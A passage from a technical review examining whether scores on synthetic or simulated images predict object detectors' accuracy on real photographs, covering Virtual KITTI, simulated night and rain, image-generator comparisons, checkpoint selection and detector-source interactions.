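Labels may also account for much of the error in the scene order. Scene 06 rises to second place on the copies because scenes 01 and 20, which have the most surplus labels, drop below it. If the copies of those two scenes had scored the same as the photographs, ρ would have been 0.9 for both detectors. Some of the drop could still come from the rendering, and the counts aren't enough to separate the two causes.

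Fokkinga and colleagues tried to even out the labels by deleting any box in the copies less than 15 pixels wide or high, but a size limit doesn't remove the large box around a car hidden behind a van. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) introduced the original Virtual KITTI in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*. They computed each box by projecting the car's whole three-dimensional outline into the image, so the box is full size even when little of the car is visible. They therefore filtered by how much of each object was visible and set the limits separately for each video, to match KITTI's own labels as closely as possible. This is a better remedy, as long as nobody adjusts the limits after seeing the detector's scores.

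Equal label counts don't ensure similar results either. Scene 18 has 1,413 labels in both versions, yet YOLOv8l produces almost four times as many false positives on the photographs. Fokkinga and colleagues found that many real objects in this scene were missing from the synthetic version. In one frame, the photograph shows at least five cars and the render shows three. The virtual camera also seems to point slightly higher than the real one. The synthetic scene was intended as a literal copy, but it differs from the real one in composition as well as appearance.

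### Closer scores in tracking, and why

The first test on these streets was much more encouraging. Gaidon and colleagues tested tracking, which means following each car from frame to frame. They took a Fast R-CNN detector (the predecessor of Faster R-CNN) trained on real images and linked its boxes into tracks with two programs, DP-MCF and MDP. The usual tracking score, MOTA, penalizes missed cars, false alarms and mix-ups between cars. DP-MCF averaged 81.7 percent on the real videos and 82.2 on the synthetic copies, and MDP averaged 85.9 and 86.0.

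There are two reasons not to expect such close agreement from a detector test. The first is that label effects partly cancel in MOTA, which penalises both false alarms and misses, so fewer of one can offset more of the other. With DP-MCF, the detector's precision rose from 96.2 percent on the real videos to 98.2 percent on the copies, while its recall fell from 88.1 to 86.7 percent. The YOLOv8l counts for scenes 01 and 20 show the same pattern on a larger scale. Gaidon and colleagues likewise attributed it to inconsistent human labelling of hidden and cut-off cars.

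The other, more serious reason is that Gaidon and colleagues searched, for each real video and its copy, for tracker settings that gave high accuracy on both and a small difference between them. Because they chose the settings partly for agreement, the agreement they found is weak evidence. In *Virtual KITTI 2*, Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020) repeated the test with Faster R-CNN and the improved renders, and got 91.5 percent on the real videos and 91.2 percent on the copies. They conclude only that, for every pair, some settings make the two scores high and similar, but a team testing a finished product can't choose its settings that way.

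Another approach is to generate the synthetic images from the labels of real ones, so that the two sets of labels cannot disagree. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) did this in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They used a GAN to generate a new image from the label map of each of 500 street photographs in the Cityscapes dataset, then tested a network trained on real Cityscapes images on both the photographs and the synthetic images. The network's accuracy on a photograph and on its synthetic counterpart correlated at about 0.7 for cars and for people. For accuracy averaged over all classes in an image, the correlation was only 0.40, or 0.46 on a larger set of 15,000 images that other networks had labelled.

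The two tests are not interchangeable, even when the images share the same labels. A correlation of 0.46 means that scores on the synthetic images account for about a fifth of the variation in scores on the photographs. The network also made different kinds of mistakes on the two sets of images. Rosenzweig and colleagues trained simple rules that could usually tell, from the network's output alone, whether it had processed a photograph or a generated image. The rules did even better when limited to regions that the network had got completely wrong. A synthetic test can therefore give a fair idea of how often a network fails on cars without showing the failures that would occur on the road. The experiment used only one network, so it did not test how well such images rank competing models.

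### Night and rain

The KITTI videos have no fog or heavy rain, so they are of little use for judging simulated weather. Fokkinga and colleagues built a second test, INDEV, to cover darkness and rain. They filmed an intersection in Eindhoven in four conditions and rebuilt it in the Unity game engine from aerial images and public models of the buildings. A program placed cars and trucks at random along the lanes, without trying to copy the real traffic. Each condition had 60 hand-labelled real frames and 1,000 rendered ones.

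| Condition | YOLOv8n, real | YOLOv8l, real | YOLOv8n, simulated | YOLOv8l, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Daylight, rain | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Night | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

All eight differences between real and simulated scores are significant at p < 0.001 in both the unpaired t-test and the KS test. The changes between conditions matter more for finding a detector's weak points. Going from day to a dry night lowers each detector's AP by 0.03 on real images. On simulated images, the drop is about six times as large, at 0.19 for YOLOv8n and 0.17 for YOLOv8l. Adding rain at night lowers AP by a further 0.11 for YOLOv8n and 0.15 for YOLOv8l on real images, but raises both scores slightly in the simulation.

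The two errors nearly cancel. From a dry day to a rainy night, YOLOv8n loses 0.14 on real images and 0.17 on simulated ones, while YOLOv8l loses 0.18 and 0.14. A team that tested only those two conditions would think its simulation was fairly accurate. It might then collect photographs of dry nights, which these detectors handle well, even though they struggle with rain at night.

The simulated rain was mostly a more reflective road surface, which evidently did not impair detection. In the simulated night, the detectors often missed distant cars. YOLOv8l missed 37 percent of the labelled vehicles in the simulated night, compared with 22 percent at the real intersection at night. Hofmeijer and colleagues summarise the study as suggesting that simulation can reproduce many of the trends in real tests. That summary fits the results for the KITTI scenes, but not those for darkness and rain at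 the intersection.

Differences in traffic may explain some of the discrepancy. Dividing the label counts by the number of frames gives 7.7 vehicles per real frame in dry daylight and 3.4 on the dry night, while the simulated frames have about six in every condition. Detection is probably easier in lighter traffic because fewer cars are hidden behind others, so the real loss of 0.03 may understate the effect of darkness alone.

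Trucks also complicate the comparison. The simulation had one truck for every eight cars, a larger share than in the real frames, and the detectors often missed the simulated trucks or misclassified them as cars. Because AP averages over classes, poor results on a class with few objects can lower the score substantially. Counting only cars brought the real and simulated results closer, though most still differed significantly.

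The size of a simulated weather effect also depends on the renderer. Cabon and colleagues ran the same detector and tracking program on the old and new versions of Virtual KITTI, which have identical streets and traffic. These are the changes in MOTA, in percentage points, relative to the plain copy:

| Simulated condition | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | −72.8 | −79.6 |
| Rain | −29.8 | −16.5 |
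| Sunset | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Morning | −6.4 | −0.9 |
| Overcast | −4.5 | −0.3 |

The conditions rank in the same order in both columns, with fog by far the worst, but the loss from rain nearly halves and the loss from morning light almost disappears. Cabon and colleagues warn that the two versions implement the conditions very differently. No real footage of the same drives in fog or rain exists, so we can't tell which column is closer to the truth.

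SHIFT, a large driving dataset made with the CARLA simulator, allows a looser comparison with real weather. In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) compared the dataset with BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos labeled by weather and time of day. They trained networks on clear daytime images from each dataset and tested them on the other conditions in the same dataset. At night, a segmentation network lost 57 percent of its daytime accuracy on BDD100K and 49 percent on SHIFT, but only 7 percent on VIPER, a dataset recorded from a video game. In rain, the losses were 22 percent on BDD100K, 35 percent on SHIFT and 11 percent on VIPER. SHIFT therefore came close to the real loss at night but overstated the loss in rain, while VIPER badly understated the loss at night. Together with the Eindhoven result, this suggests that simulators have no consistent bias that a team could correct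 for.

The SHIFT experiment trained separate networks on SHIFT's synthetic images and BDD100K's real ones, so it did not show how a detector trained on real images performs on synthetic scenes. Its results also leave room for disagreement about what counts as the same trend. Sun and colleagues describe the decline in detection performance across conditions as compatible between the two datasets. Fokkinga and colleagues point out that, in the same results, the detectors did best under overcast skies on BDD100K and in clear weather on SHIFT.

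Checking simulated weather properly requires real recordings in which little but the weather changes. Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues note in *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap* (2020) that public roads don't allow that kind of control, which is why carmakers also use closed proving grounds. In *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space*, Reway, Drechsler and colleagues compared real and virtual tests by day, at night and in fog, but they tested an algorithm that finds free space, not an object detector.

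### A check that needs no labels

All these comparisons require labelled photographs, and a team that has many of them has less need of a simulation. Fokkinga and colleagues therefore looked for a way to judge a simulation without labels. They plotted each predicted box's confidence against the height of its lower edge in the image, which indicates the object's distance from the camera. They then fitted one curve to the real points and another to the simulated points, and tested whether the curves differed.

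On the KITTI scenes, the curves matched in three of ten cases (YOLOv8n in scenes 01 and 06, and YOLOv8l in scene 02). Matching curves did not reliably indicate similar AP. YOLOv8n's curves matched in scene 01, where the gap between real and copied AP was the largest of the ten cases at 0.15, but not in scene 02, where the gap was 0.01. The curves also fit the data poorly, particularly for the simulated intersection, where they explained between 3 and 9 percent of the variation in YOLOv8l's confidence. Fokkinga and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a way to validate a simulated test without real data, and suggest using more flexible curves and analysing different parts of the image separately.

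### Putting different detectors in order

Results on the synthetic images seem to predict the ranking of the two YOLO models perfectly. YOLOv8l beats YOLOv8n on both the real and the synthetic images in all five KITTI scenes and all four conditions at the intersection.

This is very weak evidence. It covers only one pair of detectors, and always picking the larger network would also have been right nine times out of nine, without any simulator. The two models have the same design and training data, so the peculiarities of rendered images probably affect them similarly. Comparing a YOLO model with a DETR-style model that has a nearly equal real score would be a much harder test.

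Even two sizes of YOLO differ more on synthetic images than on real ones. Averaged over the nine settings, the larger model leads by 0.09 AP on real images and by 0.13 on synthetic ones, and its lead is larger on the synthetic images in eight of the nine. The smaller model loses more AP on rendered images, a detector-source interaction of about 0.05 AP. This didn't change the ranking because the larger model was already well ahead, but an interaction of the same size could reverse the order of two detectors that differed by 0.03.

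The tracking experiment is somewhat more informative because neither program was better on every video. Gaidon and colleagues found that MDP beat DP-MCF on four of the five real videos and lost on the forest road. The same program won on the synthetic copy of each video. But the tuning that rewarded agreement between real and synthetic scores may have contributed to this match too, and both programs used the same type of detector.

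Sun and colleagues compared YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN by correcting its boxes in several successive stages. They report that the ranking on SHIFT was compatible with that on BDD100K, but give no rank correlation. They trained each detector separately on each dataset, so the finding applies to choosing which design to train. It doesn't show that SHIFT would correctly rank detectors already trained on photographs.

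The best evidence on that question comes from a study of driving scenes made with a diffusion model. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) started with real recordings of two urban districts in South Korea and a detailed virtual model of those districts. They placed each recorded drive in the virtual model, replaced every vehicle with the most similar one in the simulator's library, and rendered the scene. A diffusion model then turned each render into a photorealistic image, guided by the render, a depth map and a map of object classes.

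The three detectors in this study predict three-dimensional boxes. FCOS3D processes one camera image at a time, while DETR3D and PETR are based on DETR and combine images from several cameras. All three were trained on real images from the two districts. Lim and colleagues then ran them on held-out real frames, on the renders of those frames and on the repainted versions, and scored all the detections against the real labels. The table gives mAP in percent.

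| Test images | FCOS3D | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 52.2 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| Rendered | 24.8 | 30.8 | 31.1 |
| Repainted by diffusion | 32.0 | 37.0 | 35.5 |

On the repainted frames, the detectors keep between 59 and 69 percent of their mAP on real ones. Part of the loss comes from placement, because the corners of the simulated vehicles' boxes were on average more than half a metre from those of the real vehicles. Repainting does not move the vehicles, so the gain of 4 to 7 points over the plain renders should be due to appearance.

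Lim and colleagues take these figures as a sign of how faithful the generated frames are. Repainting moved every detector's score closer to its score on real frames, but it made the ranking less accurate. PETR leads DETR3D by 7.0 points of mAP on real frames and by 0.3 on the renders, but trails it by 1.5 on the repainted frames. A team that chose between the two using the repainted frames would pick DETR3D, the weaker detector on real frames.

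The reversal could be chance, because 1.5 points is a small difference and the experiment covers only three detectors, with no repeated training runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for the disappearance of a 7-point lead. Lim and colleagues also report NDS, a score that combines mAP with errors in position, size and direction. PETR has the highest NDS on real frames, and DETR3D has the highest on both kinds of synthetic frame. PETR may depend more on details that neither the renderer nor the diffusion model reproduces, or it may suffer more from the misplaced vehicles, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

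Comparisons like this one are rare. Recent work on the gap between simulation and reality often measures something else. For example, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) judges the perception gap by how similar simulated camera images and laser scans are to real ones, not by how several detectors perform on them. Studies that rank many finished models come from robotics, and their results conflict. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine robot-control models in simulation and in reality and found rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.58, depending on the measure of success. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four models.

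The higher figure pools the four models over several levels of difficulty, so it may overstate how well the simulation ranks them. A detector study could avoid this by running ten or more detectors from different families on matched photographs and renders of a fixed set of scenes, all labelled by the same rules. No published study seems to have done this yet.

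## Testing synthetic-trained detectors on images from the same source

A high score on held-out images from the training source shows that a detector has learned to detect objects in that source's images, but it is a poor predictor of accuracy on photographs. In the most direct comparison of image generators, the source with the highest score on synthetic images had the lowest score on photographs.

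### Five image generators

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compares text-to-image models, most of them diffusion models. Its main experiments concern image classification, where a network names the object in an image without drawing a box around it, but a smaller experiment covers detection.

They picked 200 classes from ImageNet and generated 500 images per class with each generator, using only the class name as the prompt. Some generators cannot place objects in specified boxes, so they labelled the images afterwards with SAM3, a segmentation model. They labelled the ImageNet photographs the same way, which avoids the mismatch between human and engine labels that distorted the Virtual KITTI comparison. They then trained a separate Faster R-CNN detector on images from each of five generators, using a ResNet-50 backbone pre-trained on ImageNet, for 26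 epochs (passes through the training set). They tested each detector on new images from the same generator and on real ImageNet photographs.

| Training images | Release of generator | AP on own synthetic test | AP on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 25.5 | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 47.7 | 11.0 |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 50.1 | 6.5 |
| Lumina2 | January 2025 | 41.9 | 6.1 |
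| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| Real photographs | – | – | 20.2 |

Qwen-Image ranks first on the synthetic tests by 19 points but last on photographs. A team that chose its generator by the synthetic score would get 3.1 AP on photographs instead of the best generator's 11.9, a regret of 8.8 points. Picking a generator at random would give 7.7 on average. Loosely drawn boxes alone don't explain the low score, because even at an IoU threshold of 0.5 the Qwen-Image detector reaches 8.2 on photographs, against 47.6 for the detector trained on real images.

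Adamkiewicz and colleagues give no rank correlation, but it can be calculated from their scores. Listed from best to worst on photographs, the generators rank 5, 3, 2, 4 and 1 on the synthetic tests. The squared differences in rank sum to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/120 = −0.7. With five generators the two-sided p-value is 0.233, so this could well be chance. The order on photographs is also uncertain, because less than 1 point separates the top two generators, less than half a point separates Flux-dev from Lumina2, and each generator has only one reported score. Swapping either pair, or both, gives values of ρ between −0.5 and −0.9. Five generators are too few to establish that the relationship is negative, but these results make it hard to believe that a same-source test ranks generators reliably.

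### Why an easy test goes with a poor training set

Each synthetic-trained detector was tested on images from the same source as its training images. The lowest of the five scores was 25.5, higher than the 20.2 that the detector trained on real images scored on photographs.

A generator that keeps drawing the same typical view of an object makes an easy test, because the new images closely resemble the training images. For the same reason it makes a poor training set. Suppose that 20 percent of the objects in photographs appear in a typical view (alone, centred, seen from the side) and the rest in some less usual one. These invented numbers compare a narrow generator with a broad one:

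| | Narrow generator | Broad generator |
|---|---|---|
| Typical views among its images | 95% | 40% |
| Typical objects its detector finds | 90% | 80% |
| Unusual objects its detector finds | 10% | 45% |
| Objects found in its own synthetic test | 86% | 59% |
| Objects found in photographs | 26% | 52% |

The detector trained on the narrow generator's images is better on typical views. These make up nearly all of its synthetic test, so its weakness on other views hardly affects its synthetic score. On photographs, the two generators rank in the opposite order, even though no individual image is flawed.

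The sample images fit this account. Adamkiewicz and colleagues observe that newer generators tend to place the main object clearly in the centre, in front of a plain or blurry background. To measure the narrowness they used density and coverage, two quantities that Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, introduced for comparing generated images with real ones. A pre-trained network first turns every image into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space of features. Draw a ball around each of the N real points, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Then, for M generated points,

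density = (1/(kM)) × Σⱼ (number of balls that contain generated point j),

coverage = (share of the N balls that contain at least one generated point).

Density measures to what extent the generated images lie where real images are common, and coverage measures how much of the real variety they reach. If the generated and real images follow the same distribution, the expected density is exactly 1, and coverage approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ for large sets of equal size, or about 0.97 with k = 5. Density can exceed 1. For example, if 1,000 real images form ten separate clusters of 100, and the generated images all land in the middle of one cluster, each inside 20 balls, then with k = 5 the density is 20/5 = 4, but the coverage is at most 0.1. Naeem and colleagues preferred density to an older measure based only on whether each generated image falls in any ball. Under that measure, a single real image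 far from the others can make many bad images count as good, because its ball is huge.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues calculated both measures on features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Generators with lower density and higher coverage generally produced classifiers that did better on photographs, and many of the poor generators combined high density with low coverage, as in the example. A few, including Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, scored low on both, which suggests that their images were unlike the real ones rather than clustered among one part of them. The detection experiment reused the class-name images, so the measurements also apply to the detectors' training images. But they describe whole images and don't separately measure the number or size of objects.

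### What the classification experiments add

The same researchers report synthetic and real accuracy for classifiers trained on images from 13 generators. The rank correlation between the two accuracies, calculated from their results, is −0.77, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.002, which is firmer than the correlation for the five detectors. The p-value is somewhat too low because several generators are versions of Stable Diffusion and are not independent. The classifier trained on SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, was right on 99.2 percent of new images from its generator and 10.3 percent of photographs. The classifier trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was right on 79.6 percent of new images from its generator and 45.5 percent of photographs. A classifier trained on real images was right on 73.0 percent of the photographs.

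A low synthetic score is not a reliable sign that a classifier will do well on photographs. The classifier trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 images had by far the lowest synthetic score, 51.6 percent, and got 30.5 percent of photographs right. The one trained on SDXL images got the same share right with a synthetic score of 83.2 percent. A low score can mean that the images are varied, but it can also mean that they are confusing or badly drawn.

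Adamkiewicz and colleagues also took a classifier trained on photographs and tested it on the generated images, where it did comparatively well. As the generators improved, their images became easier for a real-trained classifier to recognise, while classifiers trained on those images became worse at recognising photographs. The newer generators therefore did not often draw the wrong object, since the real-trained classifier would have failed on such images. The synthetic-trained classifiers did learn, since most of them were nearly perfect on new images from their own source. The problem is mostly with the set of images as a whole, although the researchers also found defects in texture and fine detail in separate tests.

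The prompts made a large difference. In a second round, a language model wrote two or three sentences about each real training image, describing the foreground, the background and the visible objects, and the generators made images from these captions. Coverage rose, density fell, and accuracy on photographs improved, especially for the generators that had done badly with class names. The gap between the two directions of transfer narrowed but did not close. With captions, the remaining problem seemed to be more that the synthetic images had shifted away from real ones than that they were crowded together.

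Variety in the captions also mattered. When the researchers generated five images from each of 100 captions per class, results fell most for the generators that depended most on detailed prompts. Captions taken from real images are a best case, because a team that trains on synthetic images for lack of photographs has none to caption.

The detection experiment had no round with captions, so we don't know whether captions would have changed the order of the five generators there. It also used only one detector. SAM3, which labelled the images automatically, probably makes more mistakes on cluttered photographs than on a single centred object, and this would lower every real score in the table, including the 20.2. But every version of the detector was tested on the same photographs with the same labels, so label errors in the test are unlikely to explain why one generator did four times as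 well as another.

### Scores at the ceiling

Studies with rendered images have a different problem, because detectors' scores on synthetic images tend to be so close to perfect that they barely differ between sources.

Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026), in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, trained YOLO11 detectors to find 32 kinds of industrial part, such as washers, screws and pneumatic fittings. One of their image sources coloured the parts with materials that a person had chosen to match the real objects, and another assigned materials at random. They trained each detector on 3,200 rendered images, validated it on 800 more, and tested it on 508 real photographs.

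In *Synthetic-to-Real Object Detection using YOLOv11 and Domain Randomization Strategies*, Torquato Niño and Gardi (2025) describe a smaller project, a competition entry in which the only object to detect was a soup can. They varied the training set by removing images taken from far away and adding cluttered scenes without a can.

| Training images | Synthetic mAP at IoU 0.5 | Real mAP at IoU 0.5 |
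|---|---|---|
| Industrial parts, random materials | 99.3 | 95.1 |
| Industrial parts, chosen materials | 99.3 | 92.5 |
| Soup can, original images | 99.5 | 87.7 |
| Soup can, no distant views | 99.5 | 88.5 |
| Soup can, added clutter | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| Soup can, added clutter, no distant views | 99.5 | 93.0 |

For the industrial parts, the 2.6-point difference on photographs is not due to random variation in training, since Araya-Martinez and colleagues averaged six runs for each source and the confidence intervals are far apart. Synthetic scores become somewhat more informative when averaged over stricter IoU thresholds. Random materials then score 97.2 on synthetic images and 82.9 on real ones, while chosen materials score 96.3 and 80.3. The synthetic scores rank the two sources correctly, but with only two sources this would happen by chance half the time. The researchers conclude that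 synthetic validation is not a discriminating proxy for real accuracy.

Torquato Niño and Gardi had tried a more demanding synthetic test. Their original images came in five variations of scene and camera. In an early experiment, they trained on four variations and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each had been held out once. Average mAP was still 0.98 or 0.99 with every augmentation method. Holding out an entire variation is a sensible precaution, but all five came from the same simulator and showed the same can.

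The synthetic scores were no help, so the two researchers looked at the detectors' output on the photographs. This suggested that the distant views caused false alarms and should be removed from training, but the detector with the best final score had trained with them. The real scores are not very reliable either. The table shows results on 159 photographs that the researchers had labelled themselves and had also used to guide their choices. The competition's organisers scored the same four detectors with their own labels and method, and got 90.5, 88.5, 91.0 and 90.0. The rank correlation between the two real tests, calculated from these figures, is only 0.4. So no synthetic test could have agreed closely with both, though both put the same detector first.

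A near-perfect score on synthetic images also may not show what kind of error a detector will make on real ones. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) reports 99.5 percent precision and 98.5 percent recall for a machine-parts detector on held-out synthetic images. On 53,569 real images, precision was still 97.4 percent but recall fell to 75.5 percent, so the detector rarely reported a part that wasn't there but missed about a quarter of those that were. The real images had labels without boxes, so these figures don't measure how accurately the detector placed its boxes, and the actual drop in performance may be larger.

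The best style of synthetic training image can depend on which real photographs the detector is tested on. Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025), in *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, rendered warehouse pallets in a realistic, a half-realistic and a random style, and trained Faster R-CNN ten times for each setting. The half-realistic images tended to help most on ordinary photographs of the warehouse, and the random ones on photographs with pallets in unusual colours and positions. Each test set had only 20 photographs, and the differences were often small. But if the pattern holds, no single ranking of the styles by synthetic score could be correct for both kinds of photograph.

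### Choosing a checkpoint

During training, software regularly saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, and normally keeps the one that does best on a validation set. A team with only synthetic images has to use some of them for validation. The detector may keep improving on synthetic images from the same source after it has begun to get worse on photographs.

Rajpura, Bojinov and Hegde (2017) reported an early example of this decline in *Object Detection Using Deep CNNs Trained on Synthetic Images*. They rendered refrigerator shelves full of packaged food and trained a detector with a GoogLeNet backbone, pre-trained on ImageNet. Accuracy on real refrigerators peaked after 25 to 50 epochs and then fell. It also fell slightly when the training set grew beyond 4,000 images, even though the larger sets contained all the images in the smaller ones. They attributed both declines to overfitting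 to synthetic images. The test had only 50 photographs, and what they called mAP was precision multiplied by recall at one confidence threshold, so the small decline with more images is weak evidence. They also didn't plot a synthetic score next to the real one, so they didn't show which checkpoint they would have chosen using a synthetic validation set.

*Unsupervised Brain Tumor Segmentation with Image-based Prompts* (2023) describes a network trained to outline artificial abnormalities in brain scans. Its accuracy on real tumours rose at first and later fell, and validation on held-out synthetic images selected a checkpoint from after the decline had begun. The proposed explanation is that the network first learns rules that also hold for real tumours, then learns the exact texture of the artificial abnormalities. The held-out images have the same texture, so both stages improve the validation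 score equally. A separate validation task was better at identifying when accuracy on real tumours peaked.

This may have affected the classification results of Adamkiewicz and colleagues. For every generator, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on synthetic validation images and tested it on photographs. If the classifiers trained on the newer generators' images reached their best accuracy on photographs early in training, this rule would have selected checkpoints that were too late and made those generators look worse than they are. This seems unlikely to explain a fall from 45.5 percent to Qwen-Image's 9.9 percent, but they don't report results for the checkpoint that did best on real images, so the size of the effect is unknown.

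Synthetic images can also work for validation. In *Synthetic Data as Validation*, Hu, Yuille and Zhou (2023) trained networks to outline liver tumours in CT scans, and compared two validation sets for choosing among 60 checkpoints. One had five scans with real tumours, and the other had 150 scans made by adding small, medium and large artificial tumours to 50 healthy livers. The scores are Dice percentages, which measure how well two outlines overlap.

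| Training tumours | Test scans | Chosen on 5 real scans | Chosen on 150 synthetic scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Same dataset as the 5 scans | 26.7 | 27.0 |
| Real | Other hospitals | 31.1 | 32.0 |
| Synthetic | Same dataset as the 5 scans | 33.4 | 34.5 |
| Synthetic | Other hospitals | 33.3 | 35.4 |

The synthetic set did better in all four rows, including the two in which the network had also trained on artificial tumours from the same program. The gains are small next to the confidence intervals, which extend about 2 to 5 points either side of each score. Still, the result suggests that we shouldn't assume a real validation set is always better than a synthetic one, because five scans can easily be unrepresentative. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because everything in the synthetic scans except the tumour was real, and the training program kept making new tumours,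 which gave the network less chance to memorise particular ones.

Choosing a checkpoint is in one respect easier than choosing a generator. All the checkpoints of a training run are tested on the same synthetic images, so the choice isn't affected by differences in difficulty between test sets, which badly distorted the comparison of generators. The detector may still be learning peculiarities of its source. A validation set from a different simulator or generator should reduce that risk, provided the two sources don't share the same peculiarities.

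Labelled photographs are the safer choice if a team can get enough of them. If a detector finds about 75 percent of real objects, a test on 200 labelled objects measures that figure with a standard error of about 3 points, provided the objects are independent. That is precise enough to detect a serious decline but not to distinguish neighbouring checkpoints. A team with only a handful of photographs may do better to train on them. Araya-Martinez and colleagues found that adding five real images to the training set raised mAP at IoU 0.5 from 95.1 to 98.5 for random materials and from 92.5 to 98.3 for chosen ones, so the choice of materials then made almost no difference.

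Yu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, proposed using unlabelled photographs to score checkpoints with two combined measurements. The first is how much a network's boxes and class probabilities move after a slight change to its weights, on the assumption that a stable network generalises better. The second compares the average features of each class, which should be similar in synthetic and real images and far from those of other classes. They report that the score tracks real accuracy well, including in synthetic-to-real tests. But their detectors had also trained on unlabelled photographs, so the method still needs testing on detectors trained only on synthetic images.

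They also point out that studies of this kind of adaptation usually choose checkpoints using labelled images from the target setting, sometimes from the test set. Published scores on real images obtained this way are higher than a team without such labels should expect.

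## Do different detectors prefer the same synthetic source?

A detector "prefers" one synthetic source to another if training on images from the first gives it higher accuracy on real photographs. Different detectors don't always prefer the same source. In the best-known example, *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) trained three detectors on two very different sources.

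### Copied streets and randomised cars

One source was Virtual KITTI, the rendered copies of five KITTI driving videos. The other used domain randomisation. A program took up to 14 cars from a set of 36 3D models, randomised their textures, positions and lighting, scattered distracting shapes such as cones and spheres among them, and put an unrelated photograph behind them. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, SSD and R-FCN, which is a two-stage detector like Faster R-CNN but does less separate computation for each region. Tremblay and colleagues tested each on 500 real KITTI images, counting only cars that were more than 40 pixels high and mostly inside the frame. The scores are AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

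| Detector | Trained on Virtual KITTI | Trained on randomised scenes | Gain from randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 79.7 | 78.1 | −1.6 |
| R-FCN | 64.6 | 71.5 | +6.9 |
| SSD | 36.1 | 46.3 | +10.2 |

The randomised scenes are better by 5.2 points on average. The detector-source interaction is the part of a result that the averages for the detector and the source don't explain. For Virtual KITTI, it is +3.4 points with Faster R-CNN, −0.9 with R-FCN and −2.5 with SSD. For the randomised scenes, the signs are reversed.

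The loss from choosing a source with one detector and then training another varies widely. A team that compared the sources using Faster R-CNN would pick Virtual KITTI, and would lose 6.9 points if it then trained R-FCN or 10.2 if it trained SSD. A team that compared them using SSD and then trained Faster R-CNN would lose only 1.6.

R-FCN and SSD gain different amounts from randomised scenes partly because R-FCN had less room to improve. Randomised scenes close 19 percent of the gap between R-FCN's score and 100, and 16 percent of the gap for SSD. Faster R-CNN differs from both however the change is measured, because its score falls.

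That drop of 1.6 points comes from one reported score per combination of detector and source. If scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, two equally good sources would differ by at least 1.6 points about one time in four, so Virtual KITTI may not be the better source for Faster R-CNN. The evidence that the two detectors respond differently to the sources is stronger. Switching sources changes R-FCN's score by 8.5 points more than Faster R-CNN's, and noise of that size would almost never produce such a difference.

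### The same detector with other starting weights

Tremblay and colleagues also reversed the ranking of the two sources for Faster R-CNN by changing its starting weights. In the main comparison, its backbone started from ImageNet weights. When training started from COCO weights instead, with the same detector design and backbone, Faster R-CNN scored 79.7 after training on Virtual KITTI and 83.7 after training on randomised scenes, a 4.0-point lead for the randomised scenes.

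Randomised scenes again gave the best result when real images were available. After synthetic training, the researchers fine-tuned the ImageNet version on 6,000 real KITTI images. It reached 98.5 AP when first trained on randomised scenes, compared with 96.9 for Virtual KITTI and 96.4 for real images alone. A team that plans to fine-tune on real images should therefore compare sources after fine-tuning, because the order beforehand can be different.

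The training procedure can also change which detector scores higher. With randomised scenes and ordinary training, Faster R-CNN scored 78.1 and R-FCN 71.5. When the pre-trained backbone was frozen so that only the later layers could learn, R-FCN scored higher, with 69.4 to Faster R-CNN's 66.4. We therefore can't conclude that Faster R-CNN generally does better with Virtual KITTI, only that it did with one set of starting weights and one training procedure.

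Even then, the better source depends on how the detector will be used. After training on randomised scenes, all three detectors had higher precision at most levels of recall, and lower precision only where recall was high. AP combines the two regions into one number. A user who sets a strict confidence threshold, accepting some missed cars to avoid false alarms, might find randomised scenes better for all three.

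The comparison has other weaknesses. The pools differed in size as well as source, with 100,000 randomised images and only 2,500 from Virtual KITTI. In a separate test with Faster R-CNN, accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 randomised images, which suggests that most of the 100,000 added little but that 2,500 may have been too few. SSD also had a different backbone from the other two detectors. The researchers stopped each training run when accuracy on the test images stopped rising and reported the best result, so every score in the table is somewhat too high.

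### Eighteen pools from one generator

A much larger experiment suggests that different detectors do agree. Nam and colleagues made their 18 COCO pools with FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model they had fine-tuned on COCO. Each pool used a different combination of fine-tuning length (60,000, 115,000 or 175,000 iterations), guidance scale (1, 3 or 5, where higher values make the image follow the prompt more closely) and number of sampling steps (16 or 28). Each pool had 10,000 images, made from the layouts of the same 10,000 real images.

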